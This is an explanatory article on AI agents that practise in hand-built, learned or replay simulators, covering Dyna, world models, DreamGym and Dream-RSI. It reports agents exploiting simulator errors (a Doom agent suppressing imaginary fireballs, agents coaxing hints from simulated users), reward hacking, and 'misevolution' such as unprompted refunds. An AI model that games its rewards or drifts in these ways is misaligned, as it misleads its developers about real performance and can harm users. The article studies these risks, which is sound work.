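# Simulated practice environments in which AI agents learn from their own past attempts, and the safety questions this raises

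## How an agent can practise on its own past attempts

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that works on a task in steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. By default, whatever it learns while repairing one piece of software is lost when it starts the next task. Researchers have been building agents that store a record of what they tried and how it turned out, then use that record to do better later. An agent may reread the record, condense it into written advice, train on it, or run a new strategy against it to see how the strategy would have performed. Much of this practice happens in simulation, outside the setting where the agent will eventually work.

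In this section, an agent practises when it keeps experience from one attempt and that experience changes its later attempts. An agent that sees one approach fail and switches to another within the same task is already using experience, but, as Shivam notes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, this does not necessarily leave anything it can use in later tasks.

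### One cycle, in a maze

The simplest example dates from 1990, when the computer scientist Richard Sutton was working on a system named Dyna. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he puts an agent in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a start, a goal and some blocked squares. The agent does not know the layout at first. At each step it observes which square it is in and moves up, down, left or right. If a barrier is in the way, it stays where it is. The rule it uses to choose a move in each square is its *policy*. An untrained policy is little better than chance, so the agent wanders for a long time before it first reaches the goal.

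Here a one-line rule scores the trip, giving +1 for entering the goal square and 0 for every other move. That number is the *reward*, and whatever assigns it (a rule, a set of tests, another model, a person) is the *evaluator*. The *trajectory* is the stored record of the trip, including each square, each move and the final outcome.

Dyna keeps an estimate e(x) of how good it is to be in each square x. After a move from x to y that earned reward r, it shifts e(x) slightly towards r + γe(y), where γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. Dyna also becomes more likely to make that move in that square if this sum exceeded the old estimate, and less likely if it fell short. The agent then returns to the start and tries again with the altered policy.

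Learning this way is slow. Early on the estimates carry no information, so the agent learns only from the last move, the one that entered the goal. On the next trip it learns about the move before that. Sutton found that each trip added a single step to the policy. Yet the trajectory of the first trip already contains a complete, if indirect, route to the goal. Practising on past attempts means learning more from such a trajectory than one pass allows.

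A language-model agent has the same parts, but they are larger. An agent fixing a bug, for example, observes the text of files and error messages, and acts by editing files and running commands. A test suite serves as the evaluator, and the trajectory may run to thousands of lines.

### What changes between attempts

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the cycle as one update:

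θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the parts of the agent that can change, τ for the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ... up to the final state), and r for the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f takes the old components, the trajectory and the feedback, and returns the new components. Over a series of tasks this becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). Each attempt therefore changes the agent that makes the next attempt, which produces the trajectory used in the next update. The designer looks for an f that maximises the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where u is usually some measure of performance. Safety affects this sum only if someone includes it in u, and nothing in f protects a cautious habit that earns no score.

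Shao and colleagues divide θ into the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order of the system's steps). Changing the model means changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This kind of change is the hardest to interpret, because nobody can tell from the new weights what the agent has learned.

An agent's memory is often plain text, and an experiment at MIT suggests that text alone can improve an agent's performance. Researchers placed 13 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no specific goal, according to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*. Every hour the island reset and the agent's session restarted, so only the agent's saved text files carried over. The researchers then told the agents to put as many objects as possible on top of the highest rock. The practised agents averaged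 10.3 objects, while 13 fresh copies of the same system averaged 3.5, according to Chip.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja trafiła na bezludną wyspę. Sprawy błyskawicznie przybrały niespodziewany obrót* (2026).

When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on a throwing technique, the time it needed to get a first block onto the rock rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, as Centrum.cz reported in *AI dostala virtuální tělo a volnost. Při hraní objevila nečekané fyzikální zákonitosti*. Another agent built better towers after they removed a mistaken note that blocks must be thrown into place. The model's weights did not change in either case. The paper had not been peer reviewed when the press reported on it. The tests took place on the island where the agents had practised, so the results are evidence that they had learned about that island, but do not show whether they became more capable elsewhere.

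Memory is one part of the *harness*, the program around a language model that also manages its prompts and tools. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an environment for testing agents that change themselves, treats an agent as a pair (M, Hₜ) of a fixed model M and a harness Hₜ that the agent may rewrite after each batch of tasks. Such an agent can write a new tool or change its rule for when to stop checking an answer. These edits can help the agent, but one bad edit can also make it do worse on many tasks unrelated to the one that prompted the change.

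An agent that searches for solutions over thousands of attempts has another part that can be changed, its *exploration policy*, the rule for choosing which lines of search to continue, how many to run in parallel and when to give up. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *Dream-RSI* (2026), a system from Google, only this rule's code changes from cycle to cycle, while the model and the evaluator stay the same.

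### Where the practice takes place

Sutton's maze is a hand-built environment, which means that people wrote its rules and it responds to any move at any time according to them. Chess programs and software sandboxes with automatic tests are also hand-built environments. Their drawback is that people have to build them, and the builders may not know everything their rules permit. On the MIT island, six of the 13 agents discovered that a block flies much farther if the agent releases it in mid-jump, which the people who made the simulation had not known.

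A *world model* is learned, so it needs no hand-written rules. It predicts what will happen next, and what reward will follow, when an agent takes a given action in a given situation. The agent can practise against these predictions. A world model can respond even to actions that nobody has tried, which is a major advantage, but its responses to those actions are guesses.

The third option is a *replay simulator*, a store of recorded attempts that lets a new strategy run without anyone repeating the original work. Zheng, Wu and colleagues compare it to a map. Someone who has explored unfamiliar country, including its dead ends, can plan a better route on paper without walking it. The simulator returns only outcomes that really happened, so it makes no prediction errors. But if the new strategy tries to continue a line of search beyond the last recorded attempt, the simulator has no outcome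 to return.

Depending on where it practises, the agent is therefore exposed to quirks in someone's code, wrong predictions, or gaps in the record. Some systems, including the oldest, combine these practice environments.

### From Dyna to language models

Dyna was new in mixing real and imagined steps. As the agent moved through the maze, it built a world model from what it saw. Between real moves, it picked squares and actions, used the model to predict the results, and applied the same update that it used for real moves. Sutton varied k, the number of imagined steps per real step. With k = 0, the agent learned by trial and error alone. With k = 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without imagined steps had learned one move, while the agent with k = 100 had a policy covering much of the maze.

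Sutton then tried changing the maze, with mixed results. After 1,000 steps he blocked the short path and opened a longer one. The original Dyna earned almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, while a version based on a different learning rule, Q-learning, found the detour after about 800. In another test he left the long path alone and opened a shortcut. Only a version that added a bonus for neglected actions found it. The bonus for each action grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it. The other versions kept using the long path, which still worked. They could not have discovered the shortcut through imagined practice, because their model contained only what they had seen or assumed. The bonus also had a drawback, because it made the agent keep re-checking its world, sometimes with moves it had good reason to think were poor.

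Long-Ji Lin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, simplified the idea with *experience replay*, which needs no world model. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) objected that the standard methods used each experience once and threw it away, although some experiences are rare and others are harmful to obtain, such as those that damage the agent. In experience replay, the agent stores each step as a quadruple (x, a, y, r), meaning that action a in state x led to state y and reward r, and presents the stored steps to its learning algorithm repeatedly. Lin replayed them in reverse order so that the moves leading to a success would get credit for it sooner. Experience replay feeds old steps to a learner, whereas in a replay simulator an agent uses a new strategy to choose among old outcomes.

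Lin tested replay, learned models and human teaching on an agent that had to survive among obstacles, food and moving enemies. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991), an earlier report of the work, found that these additions sped up learning and in many cases improved final performance. Lin also warned that old experience may become useless or harmful if the laws of the environment change, and that replay can mislead even when they don't. For example, if an action brings a heavy penalty four times out of five but the agent has just escaped it, replaying that one step many times will teach the agent that the action is harmless.

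Reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes this work, went on to master Go, chess and a range of video games, all in simulators with an unambiguous score. Attention then shifted to language models, because they learn from human text and handle a far wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this shift sacrificed the ability to discover what no human has written down. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own interaction with an environment, over months or years, with rewards based on measured consequences rather than a human rater's opinion of the plan. In their scheme, agents can use world models to plan.

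Silver and Sutton's strongest example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof checker. Theorem proving is a favourable case because the checker accepts or rejects each proof instantly and with little computation. Their other examples are a health assistant rewarded on measures such as heart rate and sleep, and a tutor rewarded on exam results. These rewards take longer to arrive and are much easier to earn in unintended ways. Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust the reward as learning goes on, but they present this only as a sketch.

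Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and uses the method behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab and is now rather sceptical of simulation. According to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations against the real world, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

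### Cheaper attempts, fewer human choices

Developers want this kind of practice because real attempts are expensive. Judging a search strategy requires using it to guide a search through many rounds of proposals and tests. Dream-RSI left one comparison out of its evaluation because another full search would have cost an estimated $100,000 or more. Some attempts also do harm. Lin had in mind a robot that might get hurt while learning, and an agent with access to a company's systems can damage other people's property. Records of past attempts add little expense because agents produce them anyway as they work.

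In ordinary fine-tuning, people assemble the training examples, so they can inspect them, remove some and add others that teach caution. They lose this control when an agent generates its own examples by learning from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues call harmful drift in such agents *misevolution*. They distinguish it from older safety problems partly because of this loss of control and partly because the agent keeps changing after it has been tested. In their example, a customer-service agent's memory shows that refunds tend to precede good ratings, so it begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for one, even though nobody wrote that rule or attacked the system. They report finding misevolution in agents built on leading models of 2025.

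Silver and Sutton accept part of the worry. They write that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see advantages. A learning agent could notice that its behaviour upsets people and adjust, and its developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did great damage, though they concede that there is no guarantee. Both advantages depend on someone being present to get upset, and no one is present in a replayed or imagined attempt.

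They also argue that the physical world may slow self-improvement, because processes such as drug trials can't be rushed. This limit applies only to attempts that must be made in the real world, and developers build simulators to reduce the number of those.

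## Built and learned simulators, and how their errors mislead an agent

A hand-built practice environment has a task, a starting state that the software can restore, a set of tools, and an automatic checker. In WebArena, a test bed for web agents, the tasks are 812 requests in plain language. The state is a group of working websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, which researchers run on their own servers. The agent can click, type and switch tabs, and it has a map, a calculator and a scratchpad. At the end, the checker tests whether the agent got the right result, regardless of the clicks it used.

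Built simulators can be hard to keep running. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Meta to train agents in WebArena by reinforcement learning. The team could operate only four servers, which limited them to four attempts at once. An agent's changes to a website can interfere with later tasks, so the team restarted the servers and reset the sites by hand after each pass through the tasks. Even then, some attempts did not execute properly, and the checker misjudged certain tasks, a fault other groups had already reported.

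Simpler environments are easier to run. ALFWorld describes a household in text and has 3,553 training tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop imitates an online shop, with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 shopping requests written by crowd workers. But the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents can overfit to the few patterns in a simplified environment and learn policies that fail outside it. If every product in a practice shop were in stock, for example, the agent would never learn what to do when one is sold out.

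### Learning the rules from recordings

A world model learns from a large set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recording. In an imagined attempt, the agent chooses an action, the model predicts the resulting state, and the agent chooses its next action based on that prediction. These steps repeat until the attempt ends.

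Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this method to train an agent that had to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft without ever practising in the game. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to do this. The system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in three phases:

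1. A network learned to predict how the video would continue, given the player's actions.
2. The researchers extended the network so that it also imitated the players' actions on a given task and predicted the reward.
3. The agent practised inside the network's predictions. Each imagined attempt started from a moment in the recordings, and the learned reward model scored what followed. A penalty kept the agent's policy close to the one it had learned by imitation.

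Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven episodes (0.7%). An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped more with harder milestones.

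Dreamer 3, an earlier version, also found diamonds. It used no human recordings, but according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), its agents took up to 100 million steps in the game itself. Dreamer 4 replaced a great deal of this game time with a great deal of recorded human play. Its own attempts took place only inside its learned simulator and were never added to the recordings.

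To check Dreamer 4's simulator directly, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. Only five were completed in the best earlier Minecraft world model, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Because practice inside it covers only short stretches, the system also learns to estimate the reward that would come after the imagined attempt stops.

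### Language models as the environment

Chen and colleagues built DreamGym as a substitute for environments like WebArena. A language model with 8 billion parameters simulates the website or household. It produces a short text list of the elements that matter rather than whole web pages. At each step it receives the agent's action, the history of the attempt, the task, and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would cause, then produces the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The same model also generates new tasks by varying those the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because the agent learns most from these.

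The store begins with real recordings and adds imagined attempts as the agent practises. This keeps the examples close to the agent's current behaviour, but a mistake in one imagined attempt can then become an example for later ones.

The team compared DreamGym with ordinary reinforcement learning on 80,000 real steps. With an 8-billion-parameter agent and one of the two learning algorithms they tried, ordinary training gave success rates of 65.0% in WebShop and 70.9% in ALFWorld. Training in DreamGym alone gave 63.9% and 66.3%, and training in DreamGym followed by 5,000 real steps gave 75.0% and 75.9%.

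Across three agent models and two algorithms, the simulation-only agents scored lower than the others in 10 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by up to nine percentage points, so Chen and colleagues somewhat overstate the results when they describe the two groups as on a par. Adding the 5,000 real steps put the simulation-trained agents ahead in nine of the 12. The results table lists simulation-only training as using no real data. This is true of the agent's own practice, but the simulator had learned from 3,600 recorded attempts for WebShop and 5,200 for ALFWorld, which amount to tens of thousands of real steps. Fewer might have been enough, since an agent trained in a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps succeeded in more than half of its WebShop tasks.

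Agents succeeded on 4.8% to 7.3% of WebArena tasks with ordinary training and on 9.1% to 14.5% with DreamGym. One passage of the paper puts the rates above 30%, but no figure in its results table is close to that. The test had 165 tasks, so the gain was roughly 5 to 13 tasks. The agents given ordinary training had to learn through four servers and a faulty checker. A simulator can evidently be better to practise in than a real environment that barely works, but we can't tell from this comparison how it would do against one that works well.

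In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the simulators themselves. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts per environment. The attempts all came from one agent, GPT-4o, and included its failures.

They then measured single-step accuracy by giving the simulator a real history and the next action, and counted its prediction as correct only if it matched the real result word for word. To test whole attempts, they let an agent finish a task inside the simulator, then repeated its actions in the original environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of those repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the original environment. The table lists results for the Qwen simulator first and the Llama simulator second, with the ratio averaged over seven agents.

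| Environment | Next state exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 99.87% / 99.71% | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 98.60% / 98.64% | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TextWorld (text adventure) | 70.60% / 70.45% | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 79.05% / 77.24% | 0.67 / 0.76 |

TextWorld has the lowest accuracy but a much better consistency ratio than WebShop. Exact matching penalises correct descriptions that are worded differently, so Li and colleagues treat the TextWorld accuracy as a lower bound. *MemWM* (2026), which also tests text simulators, relies on a measure of structured state instead, because matching the wording is not enough to judge a simulator. Errors matter more in WebShop, where the simulator has trouble predicting the search results that determine what the agent can buy.

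Some results were much worse than the averages. GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, completed every TextWorld task inside the Qwen simulator, but its actions worked only 69% of the time when the researchers repeated them in the original game. Its consistency ratio in WebShop was 0.16. Li and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contain few examples of what a weak agent does because GPT-4o rarely did the same things.

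In all these results, "real" means the original ALFWorld or WebShop, which are also simulations. The consistency ratio measures how well a learned simulator copies a hand-built one. It doesn't measure how well either matches a live shop.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator predicts 99% of steps correctly and an attempt takes 30 steps. If the errors were independent, about 74% of attempts (0.99³⁰) would contain no errors. At the 99.87% accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for ALFWorld, the share would be 96%. At the 79% they measured for WebShop, fewer than one attempt in ten would get through ten steps without an error.

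Errors cluster, so treating them as independent is only an approximation. In WebShop, predicting the result of a search is much harder than predicting what the "back" button does. If errors are concentrated in certain attempts, more attempts are error-free than the formula gives. After an error, however, the simulator continues from a false history, which makes further errors more likely. The accuracy figures do not reflect this effect, because Li and colleagues gave the simulator a correct history each time.

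An error in a simulator may also have no effect on the outcome. The consistency ratio in WebShop is 0.67, and it would be far lower if every wrong word on a page ruined the purchase.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward for any single step, ε_P the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, R_max the largest possible reward for a step, and γ the discount on later rewards. The difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real environment is then at most

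ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)²

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, and the effect of errors in predicting the next state can grow with its square. If rewards are predicted perfectly, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.01, then the bound at γ = 0.9 is 1.8, out of a maximum possible value of 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100. Chen and colleagues say that both errors can be very small in practice. But ε_P is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the recorded data, so it can be large even when average accuracy is high.

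Designers can slow the accumulation of errors. Hafner and colleagues found that one common way of training video models led to subtle errors that built up from frame to frame, and they avoided this by having the network predict clean frames directly. They also added a little noise to the network's past input frames to make it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

### An agent that learned to extinguish imaginary fireballs

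Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including exploiting simulator errors that favour the agent. If the errors were random, they would mostly make practice less efficient. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of this exploitation.

"World Models" used a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. An agent that moved at random first played 10,000 games. From the recordings, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then practised entirely in the simulation these two networks produced. An evolutionary algorithm varied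 the controller and favoured the variants that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could put it out by moving in a certain way. Neither tactic works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy leads the agent into states unlike those in the recordings, where the predictions are wrong. They had also given the controller access to the prediction network's internal memory, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that the agent was exploiting the quirks of a neural network, unlike people who exploit a programmer's oversight in a hand-built game.

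Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the learned game less predictable. The prediction network produces several possible futures with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
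|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller's score was almost perfect in the learned game but slightly worse than random in the real one. The program nearly always chose the most likely future, in which monsters never fire, so the controller never learned to dodge. At 1.15, fireballs appeared and took less predictable paths. Tricks that depend on the network's exact response often fail then, while real dodging still works. The learned game was now harder than Doom, and the controller scored higher in Doom than in practice. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less, though its results also varied less.

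The low-temperature scores reflect two problems, a simulator that leaves out the danger and an agent that exploits a flaw, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The scores also vary widely and come from only one scenario in one game, but a fall from over 2,000 to under 200 is far too large to be chance.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, shows that this problem is general. The paper calls a world model exploitable if some policy A earns more than some policy B in the model but less in reality. It proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, such a pair exists for essentially any world model that does not rank all policies exactly as reality does. The proof excludes trivial models in which every policy earns the same. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not reliably remove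 the problem.

The theorem does not address how much the agent loses by choosing the wrong policy, or how likely training is to find that policy. A slightly wrong world model may reverse the ranking only of policies that are nearly equally good. The paper therefore also defines a weaker form of exploitation, with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which it cannot occur. The same mathematics covers reward hacking, where the flaw is in the evaluator rather than the predicted world.

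### The same problem in language-model simulators

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to simulate a growing range of software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) does this without access to the original environment. A language model receives tool descriptions, an example attempt and the expected response format, then makes up plausible responses to the agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a world model to produce terminal output, replies from other programs and the contents of app screens.

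*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports that these simulators produce hallucinations, logical contradictions and "silent state drift", and that these errors corrupt the reward signal. Silent state drift is a change in the simulated world that no action caused. For instance, a simulated shop might lose an item from the basket and then mark a correct purchase as a failure. An agent that trains on enough such rewards learns the wrong behaviour, even if it isn't exploiting the simulator.

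*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a case of exploitation much like the one in Doom. A language model plays the user, giving the agent instructions and answering its questions. Agents can learn to phrase things so that the simulated user gives extra hints or more favourable replies. The researchers trained one agent with the simulated user at a temperature of 0.1 and another at 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards in training and earned them sooner, but its performance fell on a separate test that used GPT-4.1. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less in training but held steady or improved on that test, and eventually overtook the other. The test also relied on a language model, so how either agent would perform with human users is unknown.

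The consistency ratios that Li and colleagues measured provide little evidence about this danger. The agents in that experiment were already trained and did not learn from the simulator, so no training process pushed them towards its errors. A simulator could pass that test and still mislead an agent that practises in it for thousands of attempts.

### Keeping practice tied to the real environment

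One remedy is to start each simulation from real data. Dreamer 4's imagined attempts start from recorded moments, so errors have less time to build up. In WebShop, Li and colleagues gave the simulator real search results to start from, and GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This worked because the simulator was bad at predicting those results, but it requires someone to query the real shop.

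The choice of training recordings also matters. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. The more varied recordings raised the consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of them among the four agents. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than a selection rich in successes, because a network trained mostly on successes will predict success too readily.

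Developers can also keep collecting data from the real environment during training. Sutton's Dyna took real steps between its imagined ones. Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of data collection for Doom, but for harder tasks they propose a slower version of Dyna's approach, in which the improved agent goes back to the real game, records new attempts and retrains the world model on them. They suggest rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, because that is where more data would most improve the model.

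*ProPlay* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar without retraining a network. Its agent keeps a graph of the stages that led to success in earlier attempts, such as boiling water and then measuring a property. The agent plans a route through the graph before each task and corrects the graph afterwards using the real outcome. It succeeded on 37.4% of 270 ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 36.3% for the best competing method, a difference of about three tasks.

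An agent can also use a world model to check an action before taking it. Buying an item in WebShop ends the attempt and cannot be undone, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-5's rose from 51.0% to 53.8% with up to four checks, but only to 51.5% with up to 50. The researchers think repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour and leads it into situations the simulator predicts less well.

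None of this replaces a final test in the real environment. In the Doom experiment, the score in the learned game fell with every increase in temperature. Anyone relying on that score would have chosen 0.10, which produced the worst agent, and only testing in the real game showed that 1.15 was best. Robotics researchers have long dealt with the gap between simulation and reality, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) urges developers of language-model agents to adopt their methods, because these agents are moving quickly from safe simulators into unpredictable production systems. If an agent's actions can delete data or spend money, even the final test needs limits on what the agent can access.

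## Testing new search strategies against recorded attempts

Dream-RSI, by Zheng and colleagues, uses a replay simulator, which avoids the prediction errors of a learned simulator. It uses recorded attempts to improve only the agent's exploration policy, which steers its search.

The searches are long. In a task named ConvDiv, for example, a coding agent tries to write a faster version of a small program for graphics processors. An evaluator checks that each version's output is correct and measures its speed, and then the agent tries again, often hundreds of times. An exploration policy determines how to use those attempts. With 110 attempts, it could follow one idea through 110 revisions, follow ten ideas through eleven revisions each, or drop weak ideas early and save the remaining attempts.

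A newly written policy may well be bad, so Dream-RSI tests each one against replayed old attempts before spending resources on using it in a live search.

### One cycle of Dream-RSI

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The current policy steers the coding agent through a live search, which produces a tree of scored attempts.
2. The system adds this tree to the trees from earlier cycles.
3. Another language-model agent, the policy-development agent, rewrites the code of the exploration policy.
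4. The system runs each version of the policy over every stored tree and scores it. The policy-development agent studies the results before it writes the next version.
5. The version with the highest average score steers the next live search.

The root of a tree is the workspace as it was before any attempts. Each attempt is a node that stores the files, the code, the evaluator's error messages and the score. The coding agent builds on an attempt by reopening the workspace saved with it. The policy can extend a branch from its latest attempt or open a new branch at the root, but it can't return to the middle of a branch, so branches meet only at the root.

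In each round, the policy picks a batch of attempts for the coding agent to make in parallel, up to the number of available workers, and receives the results before picking the next batch. An empty batch ends the search. The first cycle uses a simple human-written policy that opens all the branches at once and keeps refining each of them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the coding agent, there are 10 branches of up to 11 attempts each, or up to 110 calls. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, there are 32 branches of up to 20 attempts each, or up to 640 calls.

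The evaluator, the interfaces and the models behind both agents stay the same, so the system never becomes better at rewriting policies. This makes it a modest form of the "recursive self-improvement" in the paper's title. Shivam also distinguishes it from the usual meaning of the term, in which an AI system helps create a better one.

The coding agent's model stays the same, but the agent starts each search with more information than it had for the last one. Its instructions require it to read every earlier proposal and its measured result, including those from previous cycles, before it suggests anything new.

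### Running a new policy over an old tree

At the start of a replay, the policy sees only the root. When it selects a branch to continue, the simulator reveals the next recorded attempt on that branch, with its score and error messages, as if the coding agent had just made it. If the branch has no more recorded attempts, the simulator returns nothing. The replay ends when the policy stops, reaches a limit on rounds or has seen the whole tree.

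One tree can be replayed in many different ways. If a tree has 10 branches of 11 attempts each, and a policy must open the branches in their original order, the policy can finish with any of about 28.5 billion different sets of revealed attempts (the sum of 11ᵇ for b from 0 to 10). One expensive search can therefore be used to test many policies, although in this example all the replays draw on the same 110 outcomes.

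A made-up tree with ten attempts is easier to follow. The scores in the table are fractions of the best score in the tree.

| Branch | 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt | 4th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | – |

Suppose a policy with two workers opens A in the first round, refines A and opens B in the second, refines B and opens C in the third, and refines A and C in the fourth. After these seven calls, it has found the best attempt in the tree, which is C's second. A policy quicker to stop might have ended after four calls in three rounds with a score of 0.8.

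### How the replay score works

A good policy finds good solutions, makes few calls and runs many of them in parallel, because parallel attempts finish sooner. Zheng and colleagues give two formulas for combining these aims. The one in their description of the method scores a single replay as

V = (best score found) − β₁N + β₂N/k

Here N is the number of attempts the policy revealed and k is the number of rounds it took. The β₁ term penalizes each attempt because the same attempt would cost money in a live search, even though replaying it costs almost nothing. The β₂ term rewards large batches.

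Under this formula, adding one useless attempt to a round that is already under way lowers the policy's score by β₁ and raises it by β₂/k. If β₂ is larger than kβ₁, the policy can raise its score by filling its batches with useless attempts.

The other formula appears in the prompt for the policy-development agent. It scores the policy over a range of budgets:

reward = (area under the quality curve) − λ × (penalty for serial work)

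Every policy has a setting between 0 and 1. Higher values make it open more branches and abandon them later. The scoring program replays the policy at several settings, records how many calls it used and how good a solution it found at each setting, and builds a curve from these points. A policy that finds good solutions with few calls has a large area under its curve.

In the example tree, suppose that the non-dominated points are 2 calls for a quality of 0.5, 4 calls for 0.8 and 7 calls for 1.0. A point is non-dominated if no other point offers at least the same quality for fewer calls, or better quality for the same number. A simple way to measure the area is to treat the curve as a staircase over the ten recorded attempts. The quality is 0 until the second call, 0.5 for the next two calls, 0.8 for the next three, and 1.0 for the last three:

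(2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.64

The penalty is the number of rounds divided by the number of calls, averaged over the settings. It equals 1 for a policy that always makes one attempt at a time, and it approaches 1/W for a policy that keeps W workers busy. If five settings use 2, 4, 4, 7 and 7 calls in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 rounds, the average is about 0.73. With a weight λ of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.07, to 0.57.

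### A policy that has seen the answers

A policy that always opens C, refines it once and stops finds the best attempt in 2 calls and 2 rounds at every setting. Its area is 0.80 because the quality is 1.0 for the last eight of the ten calls. Its penalty is the maximum because C's second attempt builds on the first, so the two can't run in parallel. Its reward is still 0.70, well above the 0.57 of the policy that searched.

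The one-rule policy is useless in a new search, where the third branch will contain some other idea. In the old tree, it chose C only because someone had already seen the results. C's first attempt scored the lowest of the three, so there was otherwise no good reason to choose it.

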